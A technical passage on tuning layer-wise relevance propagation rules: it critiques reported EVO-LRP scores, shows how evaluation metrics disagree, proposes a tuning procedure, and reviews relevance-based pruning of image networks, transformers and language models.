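| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.481 | 0.616 |

The tuned alpha-beta rule beat LRP-0 on all three measures. The tuned epsilon rule produced the sparsest heatmaps, as expected from a rule that filters out weakly active neurons, but they were no more faithful than those of LRP-0.

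The alpha-beta heatmaps tuned for sparseness traced the outlines of objects, while those tuned for faithfulness or low sensitivity covered broader regions. Zhang and colleagues interpret the outlines as a sign that the model may recognize objects by their contours. But the same network also produced the broader heatmaps, so the outlines may come from tuning for sparseness, since an outline contains fewer pixels than a filled shape.

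They also searched for settings that did well on both measures at once. One reached 1.44 for faithfulness and 0.672 for sparseness, almost the same as in the separate searches, so the two targets did not conflict much, at least for this rule.

### How far the EVO-LRP results can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but they report 1.46 for the tuned alpha-beta rule and 2.24 for LIME, so the scores cannot follow that definition. Without knowing what the software computed, readers cannot tell whether the tuned heatmaps are more faithful, or by how much.

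The definition would be a problem even if the numbers matched it, because taking the absolute value treats a correlation of −0.8 like one of +0.8. A heatmap with every sign reversed would get the same score as the original, although it shows all the evidence for the class as evidence against it.

The sparseness formula is also inconsistent with the reported scores. As printed, it divides the sum of the absolute relevances by the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is never below 1 and rises as a heatmap becomes less sparse, from 1 if a single pixel holds all the relevance to 224 if the relevance is uniform over 224 by 224 pixels. The reported scores lie between 0 and 1, and higher scores are supposed to mean sparser heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues may have used the Gini index, which lies between 0 and 1 and rises with sparseness.

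They also state that sensitivity lies between 0 and 1, but LRP-0 scores 1.16. Their formula measures the change in the heatmap without dividing by the heatmap's magnitude. Unless the software rescales the heatmaps first, multiplying every relevance score by 0.1 would cut sensitivity to a tenth without changing the pattern. With the epsilon rule, a search could lower sensitivity in this way by raising ε, because a larger ε discards more relevance in every layer.

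The epsilon result is also odd because the tuned rule scored only 0.058 for faithfulness. The search range includes values of ε so small that the rule is practically LRP-0, and at those values it should score about 0.086. The search may have missed these settings, 64 images may have been too few, or the two rules may have run in different software.

The choice of baselines is a larger weakness in the evidence. LRP-0 is the only untuned LRP method in the comparison, and earlier tests had shown that using it in every layer of VGG-16 gives poor heatmaps. Beating it does not show that tuning improves on an established composite. Pahde and colleagues measured sparseness and average sensitivity for two such composites on VGG-16. After canonization, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 had a sparseness of 0.84, and EpsilonPlus had a sensitivity of 0.21. Both look better than the tuned scores of 0.670 for sparseness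 and 0.273 for sensitivity. The two studies may have processed their heatmaps differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but it remains unclear whether 300 rounds of tuning improve on an established composite.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure class sensitivity either. To show the evidence for one class, they subtract the average heatmap over all classes. The resulting heatmaps for "wine bottle" and "French loaf" clearly differ, with the bottle positive in one and the loaf positive in the other. But the subtraction removes what the heatmaps have in common, so the pictures do not show how similar they were before it. This matters because the alpha-beta rule in the dense layers tends to make the heatmaps for different classes alike.

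Zhang and colleagues also let the search assign different rules to different layers, but this did not consistently beat one rule with tuned values. We can infer little about composites from this result. A search over rule assignments can always give every layer the same rule, so its best possible score on the tuning images is at least as high as that of a single rule. If it does worse, the algorithm has failed to find the best setting. Three rules and 16 layers allow about 43 million assignments, even before choosing α or ε. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the number of dimensions and the amount of computation required.

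### Formulas in place of a search

Tying the settings to a property of the model reduces the number of choices. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* for support vector machines and k-nearest neighbours, two older kinds of classifier that compare an input with stored examples. They rewrote these classifiers as equivalent small neural networks and then applied LRP.

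One of their settings, η, places the reference point somewhere between the origin (η = 0) and the midpoint between two stored examples of opposite classes (η = 1). For a support vector machine, they compute it from g, a number that controls how sharply the model responds to distance:

η = 0.4 · log₁₀ g + 0.4, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A smooth model with g = 0.1 gets η = 0, and a sharper one with g = 10 gets η = 0.8. The user doesn't have to tune anything. In a feature-removal test with 300 reserved examples per dataset, the method was best or second best on 8 of 11 datasets for support vector machines and best on 9 of 11 for nearest neighbours.

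Bley and colleagues found the formula by experiment, so it was tuned too. But it has two constants and works across 11 datasets, so it can overfit a single metric much less than 16 free values tuned on 64 images. Montavon's scaled ε for VGG-16 follows the same idea, though without a comparable test.

### When metrics disagree

A search maximizes a single score, and the choice of score can determine which settings it selects. The table gives the scores that Pahde and colleagues measured for three untuned settings on the canonized VGG-16.

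| Measure | z-plus in every layer | EpsilonPlus | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparseness (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| relevance rank accuracy (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| relevance mass accuracy (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
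| random-logit similarity (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Someone who values robustness would choose z-plus, even though its heatmap is the same for every class. Of the two composites, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 does better on sparseness and EpsilonPlus does better on class sensitivity, while neither is clearly better on faithfulness.

The two localization measures also give conflicting results for EpsilonAlpha2Beta1, which has the highest mass accuracy but the lowest rank accuracy. This can happen when a few pixels with very high relevance lie on the object and many weaker ones are scattered around it. The strong pixels hold most of the total relevance, but each counts only once in the ranking.

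Improving one property of a heatmap can limit another. Pahde and colleagues found that canonization often made heatmaps for different classes more similar. They attributed this to relevance becoming more concentrated on the object. If a photograph contains only a dog, good heatmaps for two breeds of dog will both highlight the dog, and their overlap will worsen the random-logit score. A search that minimizes this similarity could therefore push relevance into the background.

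A metric may also fail to distinguish the candidate settings. For the canonized EfficientNet-B0, Pahde and colleagues calculated a second faithfulness measure, the correlation between the relevance of hidden pixels and the change in the output. It was 0.0 for all three settings because hiding the pixels hardly changed the output, so a search using this measure would have chosen among them by chance.

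### How tuning can inflate apparent faithfulness

When many settings are compared, the highest score usually overstates how good that setting is. Suppose 100 settings are equally good, and heatmap faithfulness varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each setting's average over 64 images then has a random error of about 0.0125. If these errors are independent, the highest of the 100 averages will be about 0.03 above the true value, as large as the faithfulness gap between z-plus and the two composites in the table. The errors are partly shared when all settings are tested on the same images, so the real effect is smaller, but it grows with the number of settings. Scoring the selected setting on new images removes this bias.

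New images don't help if the metric itself is flawed, and pixel-flipping results depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. For the edge detector that subtracts a black pixel (0) from a white one (1), LRP-0 gives all the relevance to the white pixel. With a black fill, removing the white pixel lowers the output from 1 to 0, so LRP-0 has ranked the pixels perfectly. With a white fill, removing the white pixel changes nothing and removing the black one lowers the output to 0, so the same heatmap has the worst possible ranking. A search over input rules with a black fill would therefore favour rules that treat black as the absence of a signal, whatever the network has learned.

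Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show how easily the settings of a quality metric can change which method scores best. They compared LRP with the plain gradient and with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, on handwritten digits. When removed pixels were replaced with random noise, LRP came last, with a score of 25.19 against 20.23 and 23.94 (lower is better). When they were replaced with a blurred image, LRP came first, with 19.31 against 22.96 and 24.87. They then varied the replacement, the number of pixels removed per step and the scaling of the heatmaps, using only options that are common in the literature. On chest X-rays, these choices could make any of the three methods score best.

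The order in which patches are removed also matters. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) replaced the removed patches with pieces of other training images. Integrated Gradients then ranked above LRP and the plain gradient when the most relevant patches were removed first, and below both when the least relevant were removed first. Both results were reversed when an image generator filled the gaps instead. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues also describe conflicting rankings from different ways of removing pixels.

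One cause of these conflicts is that removing pixels creates images unlike any the network saw in training. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the class score can then fall because useful pixels are gone or because the image is unfamiliar. To see how networks react to unfamiliar images, Blücher and colleagues removed random patches and measured how much of the class probability remained. The type of fill made the largest difference, with a typical variation of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches and 0.037 for their shape. Training also mattered. When patches of constant colour covered much of the image, one of two differently trained ResNet-50 networks stayed confident in the right class and the other did not.

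These studies compare LRP with other methods, not LRP rules with each other. But a search over rules uses the same tests, often to choose between settings whose scores differ by only a few hundredths. If changing the fill can move LRP from last place to first, it can probably also change which γ scores best.

Blücher and colleagues propose running the test twice, removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first, and using the gap between the two curves. Replacing pixels with unnatural values lowers the class score in either order, so much of this effect cancels in the difference. The gap ranked the methods consistently across 40 ways of removing pixels. Gibaru and Nyiri used the same kind of gap in their blurring test on VGG-16. The gap is a better target for a search than either curve alone, but it still depends on artificial images.

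### A procedure for tuning

A user who wants to tune the rules for a particular network can guard against most of these problems as follows.

1. **Fix the network and the purpose.** Canonize the network first, because the best γ may change. If the heatmap has to explain why the network chose one class over another, class sensitivity must be part of the evaluation.
2. **Choose the metrics before the search.** Use one as the target and a second, of a different kind, as a check. The gap between the two removal curves and the random-logit test make a reasonable pair. Pruning performance is an alternative target if the user needs relevance for neurons instead of pixels. Write down the fill, the patch size and any scaling of the heatmaps.
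3. **Split the images.** Tune on one set and keep another for a single final comparison.
4. **Keep the search small and include a preset.** For VGG-16, one could start from EpsilonGammaBox and try γ values of 0.04, 0.1, 0.25 and 1 separately in the lower and upper convolutional layers. These 16 settings include the default of 0.25 throughout.
5. **Reject settings that fail the check.** If a setting raises faithfulness but makes the heatmaps for different classes more alike than the preset does, it has gained one property at the expense of another.
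6. **Compare the winner with the preset on the held-out images.** Calculate the difference image by image, because some images are easier to explain than others, and repeat the test with a second fill.

For the last step, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* recommends adding two reference points, a random removal order and the best-scoring order, found by brute force. If the random order scores 0, the preset 0.39, the tuned setting 0.41 and the brute-force order 0.80, tuning has achieved only about 5% of the possible improvement over the preset. That may not justify giving up a setting that other researchers know and can reproduce.

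A more thorough version repeats the final comparison under many settings of the metric and averages the ranks, as Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest. They used 18 combinations of fill, step size and scaling for each dataset. The computation grows in proportion to the number of settings, so this is practical for a handful of candidates but not for thousands. The ranks also depend on which candidates are compared, so they do not carry over to other studies.

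If the tuned setting scores better than the preset with one pixel fill but worse with another, the preset is the safer choice. If the tuned setting consistently scores better on held-out images, that is good evidence for using it on that network and that kind of image. It doesn't justify making the tuned values a new default, because the best γ for pixel flipping was 0.3 on VGG-16 but 0.07 on the digit network of Maess and colleagues.

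## Using relevance to prune networks as a test of the rules

Pruning experiments test the rules without requiring anyone to judge a heatmap. If relevance measures how much the network depends on each part, accuracy should fall most slowly when the least relevant parts are removed first. The epsilon rule does best in this test on convolutional networks, although it gives poor heatmaps when used throughout a deep image classifier.

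### How the test works

Researchers usually remove whole convolutional filters:

1. Choose reference images, often ten per class, and run LRP for the correct class of each.
2. Add up each filter's relevance over all positions, and average the totals over the images.
3. Remove the filters with the lowest scores.
4. Measure the accuracy on other images, and repeat with more filters removed.

The result is a curve of accuracy against the share of filters removed, and a random order of removal serves as a baseline.

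Step 2 discards all information about position. Suppose one rule gives a filter relevance of (3, −2, 1, 0) at four positions, and another gives it 0.5 at each. Both sum to 2, so the test cannot distinguish the rules here, although they would produce different heatmaps. A good pruning result therefore doesn't show that a rule divides relevance correctly among pixels.

### Z-plus against other pruning criteria

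In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) used z-plus in every layer. They chose it because it follows the paths that support the selected outputs, is robust to gradient shattering, and is based on deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that Sixt and Landgraf later criticized. They started each backward pass with a relevance of 1 instead of the logit to weight every reference image equally.

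They compared z-plus with three other criteria: the size of a filter's weights, the size of its gradient, and a Taylor criterion, which uses the gradient to estimate how removing the filter would change the training loss. They adapted AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 to five smaller datasets, then repeatedly removed 5% of the filters and retrained the network. The table gives some of the resulting test accuracies in percent.

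| Network, dataset and share removed | Unpruned | z-plus | Weight | Taylor | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 15 kinds of scene, 55% | 88.6 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| VGG-16, 102 kinds of flower, 70% | 82.3 | 74.6 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 70.5 |
| VGG-16, cats and dogs, 60% | 99.4 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| ResNet-50, 15 kinds of scene, 55% | 88.3 | 85.4 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 78.7 |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs, 60% | 98.4 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 93.1 |

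Z-plus led in most comparisons, although the weight criterion was slightly ahead on AlexNet for two datasets. Retraining can repair the damage from a bad choice of filters, so pruning without it is a stricter test of relevance. Yeom and colleagues ran this test on three randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with ten reference images per class. At the pruning rates where the gap was widest, z-plus beat the Taylor criterion by 10 percentage points on VGG-16, 62 on ResNet-18 and 52 on ResNet-50.

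A z-plus heatmap hardly depends on the class being explained, but this probably does little harm when pruning, because the reference images come only from the classes that the pruned network must recognize. A filter that responds to boats is inactive on photographs of dogs, so it gets no relevance whichever output the user explains.

Part of the lead may come from which layers z-plus prunes. Under z-plus, every layer has the same total relevance, apart from what the biases absorb. VGG-16 has 64 filters in its first layer and 512 in each of its upper layers, so the average filter has eight times as much relevance in the first layer as in an upper one. When all filters are ranked together, pruning therefore removes mostly upper filters, as Yeom and colleagues observed. The other criteria don't share a common scale across layers, and pruning with them sometimes disconnected the input from the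 output unless each layer was normalized separately.

Removing upper filters also saves less computation. On the scene dataset, VGG-16 with 55% of its filters removed needed 6.9 billion multiply-and-add operations per image when pruned with z-plus and 4.7 billion when pruned with the Taylor criterion. A comparison at equal computation could be less favourable to z-plus.

### Different rankings can work equally well

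Yeom and colleagues also pruned small networks that classify points in a plane. Each had three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, and they removed a third of all hidden neurons at once. With five reference points per class, networks pruned with z-plus had accuracies of 99.9%, 99.9% and 91.9% on three datasets. Those pruned with the weight criterion did almost as well, with 99.6%, 97.1% and 91.0%, while those pruned with the Taylor criterion reached only 84.7%, 87.2% and 77.3%.

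But the 250 neurons that z-plus ranked as least important overlapped by at most 10% with the 250 that the weight criterion ranked lowest. In a network with so many spare neurons, several different sets are dispensable, so high accuracy after pruning does not show which ranking is correct.

Neurons also affect each other's importance. If either of two filters is enough to recognize a class, the network can lose one of them without harm but not both. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) points out that removing filters changes how relevance spreads through the rest. In 2 of 20 runs on cats and dogs, Yeom and colleagues saw VGG-16's accuracy fall when about half the filters were gone, then recover as they removed more, and they could not explain why.

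They left open whether the rules that other researchers recommend for heatmaps would also improve pruning.

### A search with pruning as the objective

In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) searched over LRP settings for pruning. They divided each network into the lowest quarter of the hidden layers, the middle half, the highest quarter and the final dense layers. Each group could have its own rule, either epsilon (ε = 0.000001), z-plus, alpha-beta or gamma (γ = 0.25). The search also covered whether to remove filters in order of signed or absolute relevance. If every group can use all four rules, there are 4⁴ × 2 = 512 combinations for a convolutional network.

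They narrowed the range of settings with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to predict which settings to try next, and then ran a grid search on what remained. They optimized for average accuracy without retraining, over 20 pruning rates from 0% to 95%.

They again used three ImageNet classes and ten reference images per class. With all 1,000 classes, VGG-16 with batch normalization and ResNet-18 could lose only a few percent of their filters before accuracy clearly fell, which would have made it hard to compare rules.

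The search also covered ViT-B/16, a transformer. Its attention heads use a softmax to weight and combine information from different parts of the image, so the search included a rule for the softmax too. The best settings all used absolute relevance.

| Network and pruned units | Lowest quarter | Middle half | Highest quarter | Dense layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, with or without batch normalization | epsilon | epsilon | epsilon | epsilon |
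| ResNet-18 | epsilon | epsilon | epsilon | alpha 2, beta 1 |
| ResNet-50 | epsilon | epsilon | epsilon | epsilon |
| ViT-B/16, attention heads | epsilon | epsilon | z-plus | alpha 2, beta 1 |
| ViT-B/16, neurons in linear layers | epsilon | alpha 2, beta 1 | gamma | gamma |

The epsilon rule was the best choice for the softmax when pruning attention heads. When pruning linear layers, the best choice was a rule that treats the attention weights as constants and sends no relevance through the softmax.

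The next table compares average accuracy for the tuned settings, a composite that earlier work had recommended for heatmaps, and other methods.

| Network | Tuned | Heatmap composite | z-plus | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
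| ResNet-50 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| ViT-B/16, linear layers | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| ViT-B/16, attention heads | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

With the tuned settings, 41% of ResNet-18's filters could be removed while keeping 95% of its original accuracy, whereas z-plus allowed only 18% of the filters to be removed. For pruning attention heads, z-plus did no better than random removal.

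Using the epsilon rule in every layer achieves most of this gain without a search. It averaged 0.656 over the four convolutional networks, practically the same as the average of the four tuned scores. On ViT-B/16 it scored 0.83 for linear layers and 0.85 for attention heads, so tuning helped only with the linear layers.

The tuned settings' small gain over the heatmap composite on convolutional networks is harder to interpret. Hatefi and colleagues attribute this composite to Kohlbrenner and colleagues but describe it as z-plus in the dense layers and epsilon everywhere else, which is the reverse of the original advice. If their code matches this description, the composite differs from the epsilon rule only in the dense layers. This would explain why it scored within 0.01 of the tuned settings on the two ResNets, which have only one dense layer each. In that case, the results would be weak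 evidence of how well presets such as EpsilonPlus work for pruning.

### Why the epsilon rule works for filters

When ε is this small, the epsilon rule is practically the same as LRP-0, which in a ReLU network assigns each neuron a relevance equal to its activation times the gradient. This product is also the simplest estimate of how much the logit would fall if pruning set the neuron's output to zero.

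The example neuron, with contributions of 3, 1 and −3.5 and an output of 0.5, shows LRP-0's advantage over z-plus for pruning. If the neuron's relevance equals its output, LRP-0 assigns the inputs relevances of 3, 1 and −3.5, which are the amounts by which the sum would fall without each of them. Z-plus assigns the third input zero relevance, so pruning by z-plus removes it first, and the output rises to 4. Pruning by absolute LRP-0 relevance removes the second input first, and the output falls only to 0.

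The noise in LRP-0 heatmaps matters less for pruning. Hatefi and colleagues suggest that relevance is less noisy in intermediate layers than at the pixels, and that summing it over a whole filter removes more of the noise. In the first layer of VGG-16, each sum covers 50,176 positions, so many errors of opposite sign can cancel. The first suggestion fits the grid test of Rao and colleagues, in which gradient × input localized well at the last convolutional layer but less well closer to the pixels.

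The Taylor criterion that z-plus beat in 2019 also uses the gradient to estimate the effect of removal, but on the loss rather than the logit. When the network is almost certain of the right class for an image, the loss is nearly flat, so that image has little influence on the ranking. Yeom and colleagues also normalized the Taylor scores within each layer. Hatefi and colleagues did not include the Taylor criterion in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of the epsilon rule's success is due to LRP and how much to starting from the logit and leaving out the normalization.

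### Negative relevance and the order of removal

In the search, the best order removed filters with relevance near zero first and kept those with strong relevance of either sign. Removing filters with negative relevance first was harmful, even though these filters count against the explained class.

On VGG-16, switching between ordering by signed relevance and ordering by absolute relevance changed the score by 0.120, more than changing the rule in any group of layers. If this change was a drop from the best score of 0.608, the epsilon rule scores about 0.49 with signed relevance, below the 0.58 of z-plus. The epsilon rule's advantage over z-plus therefore seems to depend on using absolute values.

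This shows that filters with negative relevance matter to the network, but it doesn't show what their negative scores mean. A filter that responds to cats can have negative relevance on a photograph of a corgi and still be essential for recognizing cats. Because the ranking uses absolute values, it would be the same even if every sign were wrong.

Averaging before taking the absolute value can also give important filters low scores. If a filter has a relevance of +3 on cat photographs and −3 on dog photographs, its average is zero, and it is among the first pruned. Taking the absolute value for each image before averaging would avoid this, but the formula Hatefi and colleagues give for their search averages first.

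### The best settings for pruning and for heatmaps

Hatefi and colleagues compared two composites on ViT-B/16, one used for heatmaps and one tuned for pruning. The heatmap composite mainly uses the gamma rule, with the epsilon rule in the linear layers around the attention step. It was more faithful in a perturbation test on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and its example heatmaps were less noisy and better localized. It did worse at pruning, scoring 0.75 against 0.87 on linear layers and 0.78 against 0.85 on attention heads.

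The earlier localization tests support the same conclusion for convolutional networks. The epsilon rule with a tiny ε is the best choice for pruning VGG-16, but Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that LRP-0 in every layer put much less relevance on the object than their composites did. The best rules for heatmaps are therefore not the best rules for pruning, at least for these networks, which answers the question that Yeom and colleagues left open.

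Heatmaps and pruning also depend on the rules in different layers. In the heatmap search by Pahde and colleagues, the rule in the lowest layers largely determined robustness. In the pruning search, the rule in the lowest quarter of the layers had the least influence of the four groups for both versions of VGG-16. A signed rule adds noise in the lowest layers that spoils a heatmap, but summing relevance over a filter largely removes this noise.

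The mismatch supports Rao and colleagues' concern that positive rules neglect inhibition inside the network, since a signed rule ranks filters better once its noise is averaged out. It does not show that positive rules are wrong at the pixel level.

### Pruning language models

In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, applied the method to language models and removed individual weights instead of filters. The relevance of a weight is the share that passes through its connection. They used the epsilon rule, with a special treatment of attention, and compared their method with Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations it receives and needs no backward pass.

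One experiment used LRP and Wanda to choose half of the weights in every row of each weight matrix, then removed them without retraining. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 128 reference texts, Wanda gave slightly lower perplexity on two of three models. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 5.48 to 6.94 with Wanda and to 7.14 with LRP. LRP improved with more data, and with 8,192 texts its perplexity on TinyLlama was 11.35, compared with 11.52 for Wanda with 128 texts.

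LRP had a clearer advantage when the aim was to isolate one ability. One test gave a small model called OPT sentences in which it must work out who receives something. Pruning with LRP could remove more weights than pruning with Wanda or the gradient before the model failed at this task. In another experiment, LRP was used to find neurons that were relevant to toxic replies but not to ordinary text. Removing 100 of them, about 0.3% of the neurons in the layers concerned, made the replies less toxic without raising perplexity.

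These experiments support LRP as a way to find the parts of a model needed for a task, but they do not compare propagation rules. Hatefi and colleagues chose the epsilon rule for its numerical stability and did not test other rules on language models.
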